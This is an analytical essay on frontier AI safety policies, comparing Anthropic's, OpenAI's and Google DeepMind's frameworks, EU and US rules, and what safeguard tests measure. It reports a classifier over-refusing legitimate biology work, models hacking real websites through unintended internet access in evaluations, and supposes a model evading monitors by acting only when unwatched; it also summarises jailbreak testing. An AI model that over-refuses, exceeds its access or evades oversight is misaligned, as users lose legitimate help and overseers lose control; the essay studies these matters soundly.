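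Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, also removed "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. These are employees with standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic reasoned that the harm it feared required many people to have an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to give them one than a theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning is plausible for attacks by novices. But Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it had to meet it, and it didn't need a regulator's consent.

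If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 in time, the policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as having a weaker model answer questions in one subject. If those were inadequate, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any model of comparable ability until the security standard was in place.

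### From a list of controls to an argument

In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, Anthropic had started in 2023 by prescribing means, though only for itself. The first version of its framework listed specific controls for each level and fixed many details of the tests. For example, Anthropic had to test every three months, use 1 per cent of its computing power to draw out a model's best performance, and keep a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the threshold.

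A year later, Anthropic checked how well it had kept to these rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic prompting techniques that might have raised the scores. In one subject, the testers had not designed their tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because no available method could predict it with confidence. This lapse is the most telling, since Anthropic had prescribed a number for something it could not measure. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had added much risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules.

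Version 2, from October 2024, replaced most of the listed controls with outcomes to achieve. Anthropic called the new standards "outcome-focused" but put no numbers on the outcomes. It set no pass mark for the attack tests, arguing that the right one depended on factors such as how fast it could detect and fix a jailbreak. Under a standard such as "highly unlikely", the people who built the safeguards also decide whether they are good enough, whereas an inspector can check a river discharge against a permit limit in kilograms.

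In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before it reached the level below. It had found that dangerous abilities do not emerge in groups that match the levels.

Version 3, from February 2026, moved furthest from prescribing safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still uses "ASL-3" as a name for safeguards already in place, but Anthropic has stopped listing controls for more capable models because it found such lists "overly rigid". Under the policy, a developer should instead make a strong safety argument, a reasoned case with evidence, that its models will not make a given kind of catastrophe significantly more likely. The change resembles the World Health Organization's move from fixed biosafety levels to each laboratory's own assessment.

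The thresholds have kept changing too. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. It redefined its threshold for automated AI research in February, clarified it in April and revised it again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

### The zone of ambiguity

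Anthropic (2026) wrote in its explanation of version 3 that thresholds set in advance had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models had clearly come close to some of these thresholds, but tests could not show whether the models had crossed them, a situation Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity".

Biology is its main example. Claude models pass most of the tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so the company can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Suppose that every model able to help a novice passes a quiz, and that 80 per cent of models unable to help also pass. A model that fails can't help a novice, but a pass only raises the odds that a model can help from even to 5 to 4. Quick tests therefore lost most of their value once nearly every new model passed them.

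Better evidence takes longer to collect. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. In February 2026 Anthropic also said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but acknowledged that this depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

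The ambiguity did limited damage to Anthropic's own safeguards, because version 2.2 specified what to do when in doubt. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would be a public event that persuaded other companies and governments to act. The ambiguity did more damage to that purpose, because "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument for action.

### The higher threshold in 2026

Anthropic now calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological. CB-1 covers helping people with basic training make known weapons, and is close to the threshold that triggered ASL-3. CB-2 covers novel weapons with the potential to do at least as much harm as covid-19. A model crosses it if it could replace the experts, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop and use such a weapon.

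By 2026, the lower threshold was no longer in serious dispute for Anthropic's best models, and the difficult decisions were about the higher one:

| Model | Date of decision | CB-1 | CB-2 | How sure Anthropic was about CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Mid-2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | "A much less clear judgment than for previous models" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Crossed | Not crossed | Held with "some uncertainty" |
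| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | Still had several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Not the point at issue | Not crossed | Judgement still poor despite better results |

Anthropic warned in the first decision that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) relies mainly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and shared several of its failings, which limited Opus 5.5's ability to replace a rare expert.

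In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise where people used Mythos 5.2 on hard scientific problems, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model saved people a lot of time on plans that probably would not work. It was also wrong about how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

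Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. He complained that outsiders could not tell what result would have counted as crossing, and he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises the related problem that this decision rested mostly on exercises with people, in which the model showed poor strategic judgement and weak ideas. The newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. Exercises with people are slow, so the decision is open to the same delay that spoiled the laboratory trial.

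These decisions use the same vocabulary as the one in May 2025, but the rule for handling doubt has changed. For Opus 4, doubt about whether the model had crossed the threshold was enough to treat it as having done so. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, but it no longer has to count unresolved doubt as a crossing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 could therefore acknowledge uncertainty and still conclude that the model fell short of the threshold.

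Anthropic has still acted on some of the doubt. It releases each of its top models in two forms, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains for the latest pair. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while only approved organisations can use Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic extended Fable 5's biological safeguards beyond those for known weapons, although it had judged the model to be below CB-2. It gave Opus 5.5 the same protection. The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* infers that real decisions now take place in the grey area between thresholds. It proposes intermediate warning levels based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model has removed.

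Safeguards can also change while the threshold decision stays the same. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, because it had been refusing too much legitimate work. Fable 5 continued to block requests on subjects such as virology and toxicology. A model's position relative to CB-1 and CB-2 therefore doesn't determine which questions it will answer.

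### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

Version 3 also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic's reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do, so one company's restraint may achieve little if the others carry on.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
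| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detecting the worst threats | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near the fourth of RAND's five levels |
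| Automated research | Log and analyse all critical AI development, test models' behaviour, and research much stronger security | The same argument for attackers backed by leading states and for malicious insiders, and evidence that the models lack dangerous goals |

Anthropic expects to satisfy both columns for known weapons. For novel weapons, it could keep every promise in the middle column and still fall short of the security it considers necessary. Crossing CB-2 might also add fairly little to its own obligations, because it has already widened its biological safeguards.

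Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers the remaining risk from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. Outside experts must review the report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's mission, requests it, or if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

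Anthropic also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic ran the comparison and graded the result itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete in October 2026, almost three months early.

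### The dispute over version 3

For critics, the biggest change was that Anthropic dropped an implied promise to pause. It had described the old policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, worry that dropping this commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risk. A pause would have been a costly and visible signal, whereas a report admitting that the risk is too high would attract much less attention if the company carried on regardless. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

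Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy was never as binding as people thought. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. Supporters also argue that when crossing a threshold brings expensive safeguards or a halt, the company that runs the tests has a reason to find that its model hasn't crossed it. Williams and Freund accept much of this. They reacted negatively at first but came to prefer honest limits to promises Anthropic would not keep. They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of safety staff, and they object that it is largely "grading its own homework".

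An event in November 2026 supports both sides. Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus that it had met the automated research threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic based its finding on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had concluded with some uncertainty that Mythos 5.2 alone did not meet the threshold.

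Under version 2.2, a finding that AI was dramatically accelerating AI progress would have required at least security able to stop theft by states. Under version 3.4, the same finding commits Anthropic mainly to the goals in the table. These lighter obligations may have made the finding easier to announce.

Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It did this even though it had dropped the implied promise. But the pause was voluntary, and Anthropic's policy also lets it decide when to resume releases.

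### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading American developers have policies with the same basic structure. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version came out in September 2025. Those versions handle the lower biology threshold as follows:

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
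|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "High": the model gives meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Required safeguard | Protections that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and strong security for the weights | A safety argument for release, and security around the second of RAND's levels |
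| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
| If the company cannot meet it | No release until the protections are sufficient | No general release until the body accepts the argument, and possibly a pause in development |

OpenAI has a higher level, "Critical", which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. An early case in the zone of ambiguity came in July 2025, when OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

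Google DeepMind's threshold is worded most like a risk budget because it refers to expected harm, but it sets no numerical limit on that harm, so an evaluator can't check a model against it by calculation. At both companies, someone inside has to judge whether the protections are "sufficient" or the argument adequate.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 weighted criteria to compare twelve companies' policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for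 decisions as serious as pausing development.

The scores predate Anthropic's version 3 and measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. They also depend on the criteria the team chose. If older industries can set numerical tolerances because they have failure rates, AI companies will score low partly because they lack the same data. But missing data doesn't explain why the median company scored zero on one governance measure, having an executive in charge of risk, because appointing one requires no measurements.

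### Laws that require companies to write the rules

Governments have mostly built on these policies and left the choice of safeguards to the companies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

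For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It then sets acceptance criteria, its rules for deciding whether the risk is acceptable given the model's tier and safeguards. It must justify those rules, leave a safety margin, and proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. The EU's AI Office receives the resulting framework.

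The Code prescribes the parts of a plan without fixing the level of risk, so two developers could fill in this form differently. One might place a model in its top biology tier for beating half of expert virologists on a test, and the other only for beating nearly all of them. The first might accept a model in that tier if attackers need 100 hours to find a jailbreak, and the second if they need 20. Both could comply if they justified their choices well enough.

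California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, prescribes less. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, choose and check safeguards, protect model weights and govern these processes internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition identifies the harms developers should plan for but doesn't set a maximum probability for them.

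New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish a framework. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have imposed a requirement on the result, by banning the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, which has no such ban.

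These rules can be placed on the scale from prescribed means to plans that companies justify for themselves:

| Rules | Who sets the threshold | How the safeguards are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic | From a fixed list |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic | To achieve a stated result that has no number |
| Anthropic's version 3, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The company | By judgement or argument, case by case |
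| EU Code of Practice | The company, in a measurable form | By the company, under acceptance criteria it must justify |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The company | By the company, in a framework it must publish |

In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argue that this end of the scale is right for AI. They compare fixed rules to guardrails on a road, which suit a technology that stays on a known path, and say AI is too varied and changes too fast for them. They want regulators to require firms to manage their own risks, which they compare to a leash that lets a dog explore while someone holds the other end. This applies Coglianese's earlier argument about food safety to a harder case, and Anthropic's experience with its own list supports the claim about fixed rules.

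The comparison also shows that the approach depends on someone enforcing it. American food inspectors can review a processor's plan and then test the meat, but an official reviewing a developer's argument about biological weapons has no such test and must judge the reasoning itself. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers' arguments are adequate, but SB 53 doesn't require a developer to get outside approval of its argument before releasing a model.

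California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to test every three months is easy to break, and Anthropic missed such a deadline by three days. A promise to take "appropriate" measures is much harder to break, so the fine gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties in California and Europe, which leaves it freer to make ambitious statements in its voluntary policy.

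## What tests of AI safeguards measure

AI companies that base their safeguards on a model's capabilities must judge whether those safeguards are good enough. Tests supply some of the evidence, but a good result doesn't by itself show that the risk of catastrophe is lower. For example, classifiers that block dangerous prompts and replies make a biological attack less likely only if they stop the requests that matter, keep stopping them when attackers change their approach, and withhold help that the attackers need and can't get elsewhere.

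| Question | What researchers measure | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the safeguard block dangerous requests? | Share of test requests that get through, and share of ordinary requests refused | For some systems |
| Does it hold against attackers who adapt? | Hours of effort needed to defeat it | For a few systems |
| Do attackers fail without the model's help? | Success with and without a model | One large public trial, on models from mid-2025 |
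| Do catastrophes become rarer? | Catastrophes per year | None, because they are too rare to count |

### Blocking requests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first weapons classifiers. In an automated test, Anthropic's researchers sent the model 10,000 prompts designed to trick it into giving harmful answers. The prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them, a reduction of about 95 per cent. The classifiers increased the share of ordinary traffic refused by only 0.38 percentage points.

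The refusal rate matters because a classifier can block every dangerous request by refusing everything. An earlier prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Human testers attacked that prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours, looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets detailed answers to a set of forbidden questions. Nobody found one that worked on all ten questions in the test. However, the low refusal rate was measured on a later version, not on the prototype that withstood those attacks. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a later version in February 2025, four people got past all eight questions in that test within days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

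The next generation did better on both counts. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the new system refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, and 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success for the attacker if a language model scored it at least half as high as the answer of a model without safeguards.

After 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, the 3/t rule gives a rough 95 per cent upper bound of 3/1,700, or one universal jailbreak in about 570 hours of work. A hundred equally skilled people working 40 hours a week would put in 4,000 hours, so the test result is consistent with up to about seven universal jailbreaks a week. The true rate may be far lower, or it may be higher for attackers who try something the testers didn't think of.

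### Attackers who adapt

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from several companies. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but that some systems were taking much longer to break. They needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later.

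How much protection seven hours provides depends on the attacker. The institute's testers are specialists, and a novice might take far longer or give up. A developer that watches for attacks may also notice and close the account before the seven hours are over. But a group prepared to spend months on a weapon can also spend a day on a jailbreak, and once somebody publishes a working one, others can use it immediately.

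The improvement also isn't industry-wide. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's safeguards failed to stop it from helping with cyberattacks, as Callahan reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*.

### When the safeguard is not running

A test result applies only to traffic that passes through the safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned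 off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual reviews could not reveal the problem.

Anthropic later had one of its models search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or from attack exercises. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it concluded that other such gaps were more likely than it had thought. It raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

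Suppose a classifier blocks 95 per cent of the dangerous requests it checks, but 2 per cent of all dangerous requests take a route it doesn't check. The overall block rate is 0.98 × 95, or about 93 per cent. But if attackers learn about the open route and all switch to it, the rate falls to zero. Testing the classifier more thoroughly would not reveal this gap, because the fault is in how Anthropic connected it.

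### How much the help is worth

Blocking a model's answers achieves little if a novice can do just as well with a search engine. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether novices do better with a model than with a search engine. They turned the safety classifiers off, so the trial measured the help that such safeguards would withhold and did not test the safeguards themselves.

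The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and some practice with language models, but no protocols and no help from scientists. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

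The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks:

- with models: 4 of 77, or 5.2 per cent
- internet only: 5 of 76, or 6.6 per cent

There were only nine successes in total, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

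Partial progress was more informative. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat the estimate as tentative.

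The pooled estimate also limits how much a perfect safeguard could have achieved. Taking away help that multiplies success by 1.42 returns a novice to the internet-only rate:

- at the central estimate: 1 − 1/1.42 ≈ 30 per cent fewer successes
- at the top of the range: 1 − 1/2.62 ≈ 62 per cent fewer
- at the bottom of the range: no benefit, since the models were a hindrance

Blocking every dangerous answer would therefore have prevented perhaps a third of the successes on a typical task, because most of the people who succeeded could have succeeded without those answers.

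These figures apply to mid-2025 models. Participants did poorly partly because the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and supplies, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they also needed to see the hands-on work demonstrated. Better models might help less with that need. Only a new trial could separate the two effects, and Anthropic has found that stronger models come out before such trials finish.

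The 2025 result may no longer hold. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in October 2026 that the company has strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials". Amodei gave no figures there, so his statement can't replace the 2025 result.

### Removing the knowledge

Classifiers are no use for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because people who run it on their own computers can simply leave them out. A developer can instead try to make the model itself less capable of harm. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit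 real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the material left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal reduced the number of tasks the model solved by about a tenth. The released model still solves more than twice as many as its predecessor, so the safeguard offset only a small part of the gain from the rest of the training. Whether this counts as a reduction in risk depends on the baseline, because the release is less dangerous than the model Moonshot could have published but more dangerous than the one it had already published.

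The test measures capability, and nobody knows how many real attacks those 9.5 percentage points would prevent. They could matter a lot if the unsolved tasks involve the most damaging flaws, but very little if attackers can use the DeepSeek model, which scores higher and is also free to download. Someone with enough computing power could also train Kimi K3.1 Pro on the missing material. If Moonshot's judgement was wrong, it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

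### What a 95 per cent cut is worth

Anthropic's first classifiers cut successful attacks in the automated test by about 95 per cent. This implies an equal percentage cut in the risk of catastrophe only if the number of attempts, the kind of attackers and their alternatives all stay the same.

Suppose 200 people a year seek dangerous help from a model with no safeguards. All of them get it, and each then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.02 a year. A classifier that stops 95 per cent of these people leaves ten with the help they wanted, and the expected number falls to 0.001. The other rows of the table each change one assumption:

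| Assumption | Catastrophes a year without the classifier | With the classifier | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 0.020 | 0.001 | 95% |
| Each person tries ten times | 0.020 | 0.008 | 60% |
| The ten who get through are ten times as dangerous as the rest | 0.029 | 0.010 | 66% |
| Half of those blocked get the same help from another model | 0.020 | 0.0105 | 48% |

In the second row, each try has a separate 5 per cent chance of success, so the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The third row accounts for the fact that people who can defeat a classifier are probably also better at other things, including building weapons. In the fourth row, the classifier works as well as it did in the test, but 95 of the 190 people it stops go elsewhere.

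Deterrence can also make the cut larger. If the classifier deters half of the 200 from trying, and nothing else changes, only five people get help, a cut of 97.5 per cent. A blocked request can also alert the developer to someone worth investigating, a benefit that a test of block rates doesn't measure.

Few real figures exist for these assumptions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories, so some attempts do occur. But a developer can report only the attempts it catches, and can't count the people who succeeded unnoticed or used another company's model.

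### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The available evidence for the last link, from safeguards to catastrophes, is argument and expert judgement. The most detailed public example concerns misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, rather than misuse by outsiders. The relevant safeguards are therefore mainly training and the monitoring of what models do inside the company.

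Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models it had on 15 July. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic lays this out like a calculation but describes the factors with phrases such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" instead of numbers. Its main claim is that its models probably can't do much in secret. In tests, they were poor at disguising their actions and at planning without writing the plan down. Anthropic therefore treats having seen no plot as evidence that there isn't one.

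It adds that a model would usually have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that Anthropic would need to notice only once. If monitoring had a one in five chance of catching each attempt, a model that made 20 independent attempts would have about a 1 per cent chance (0.8²⁰) of escaping notice. But if the model could tell when nobody was watching and acted only then, making 20 attempts might be no more likely to get it caught than making one.

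Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". The Next Web reports that it chose "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz cites those incidents against the claim that Anthropic would notice. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

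### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

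METR's reassurance comes mostly from the second of Anthropic's three factors. The models could not do enough harm, regardless of what they tried or how well anyone monitored them. This is a good reason to think that the models of July 2026 were safe, but it is little evidence that the safeguards worked. A more capable model could do more harm under the same monitoring, and the lack of serious harm from earlier models would not show whether the monitoring could stop it.

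Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the report for METR, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. That version included examples missing from the public one. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

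METR had much more access for its second review, in November, which covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic and METR could thus agree about the level of risk while unsure whether the models had crossed the threshold.

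## Whether capability tiers amount to an apportionment of risk

METR and Anthropic were judging one company's models. Other companies judge their own models of similar ability, so anyone who wanted the total risk would have to combine verbal ratings such as "low". Capability tiers are arguably an unstated form of apportionment, because models in the same tier get similar safeguards and so may each end up with a similar share of whatever risk society has tacitly accepted.

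Apportionment in the full sense has four parts, which can serve as tests:

- a total, meaning a stated limit on the harm from all sources together
- a rule of division, which gives each source its part of that limit
- a link from safeguards to residual risk, so that a source with the required safeguards stays within its part
- an adjustment when sources multiply, by shrinking the parts or refusing new sources

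| Rules | Total | Rule of division | Link to residual risk | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | Equal parts for an assumed 100 failure conditions | Calculated for hardware, not for software | None |
| A river with a pollution cap | Kilograms a day | The state assigns the parts | Measured at pipes, uncertain for storm drains | A new plant must fit within the cap |
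| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | None | None between companies | Judged inside each company | None |
| EU Code of Practice | None | None between companies | Each developer must justify its own | None |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None | None | Each developer describes its own | None |

Aviation also doesn't adjust its limits to the number of failure conditions, so an aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions could exceed the risk budget. But its limits were set by dividing a total, and anyone can multiply them by the number of conditions to check the result against that total. California's SB 53 defines how severe an event must be to count as catastrophic, but doesn't specify how often such events may happen.

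The EU Code comes closest on paper to apportioning risk, because a developer could write its acceptance criteria as a yearly probability. But another developer could choose a probability a thousand times higher, and the Code sets no limit on their total. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each Risk Report to cover all of the company's publicly deployed models and assess the overall risk, but it doesn't require Anthropic to reduce the risk from each model as it releases more.

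### What a threshold implies about tolerable risk

The case for calling capability tiers an apportionment of risk starts with the idea that a capability threshold expresses a tolerable level of risk as an ability testers can look for. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that a company should first decide how much risk is too much, then use that limit to help set its capability thresholds. They wrote that it should rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because abilities are easier to test than risks.

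Suppose a company tolerates one catastrophe in 10,000 years from any one model, and its safeguards stop 95 per cent of the harm. (All the risk figures in this example and the ones that follow are invented.) It can then work out where two thresholds belong:

- safeguards start when a model without them would reach 10⁻⁴ a year
- those safeguards are enough until the unprotected risk reaches 10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻³ a year, where a stronger tier has to begin

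Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with no stated risk tolerance still implies one by its choice of safeguards. An outsider who knew that the safeguards stopped 95 per cent of the harm could infer that the company accepts 20 times as much unprotected risk at the top of the tier as at the bottom. But the outsider could not work out the tolerance of 10⁻⁴, because the same thresholds and safeguards would correspond to a tolerance of 10⁻² if the abilities in question were a hundred times as dangerous as the company assumed.

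The example also shows that models in the same tier can carry different risks. A model just above the lower threshold has a residual risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. A model just below the upper threshold has the same safeguards but a residual risk of nearly 10⁻⁴ a year, about 20 times as much. A model just below the lower threshold has no special safeguards and also carries a risk of nearly 10⁻⁴ a year.

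No company is known to have derived its thresholds this way. Stelling and colleagues argue that a stated risk tolerance would make any weakening of the thresholds visible. Anthropic has reworded its thresholds several times in 2026, and without a stated tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether a new wording allows more risk than the old one.

Koessler and colleagues thought regulators were the most legitimate choice to set the tolerance. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts rated 98 statements about thresholds and generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set them alone. Companies currently set them alone, which is tolerable for an internal policy but a poor basis for claiming that society has accepted the resulting shares of risk.

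### Shares of an unknown total

The other argument in favour is arithmetical. If similar models have similar safeguards, each one's share of the risk can be calculated without knowing the risk itself:

share of one model = its residual risk ÷ the sum of all the residual risks

If twenty models have equal risk r, each model's share is r ÷ 20r, or 5 per cent. The r cancels, so the share is the same whether r is one in a million or one in a thousand. If one model has ten times the exposure of each of the others, for instance because ten times as many people use it, its share is 10 ÷ (10 + 19), or about 34 per cent.

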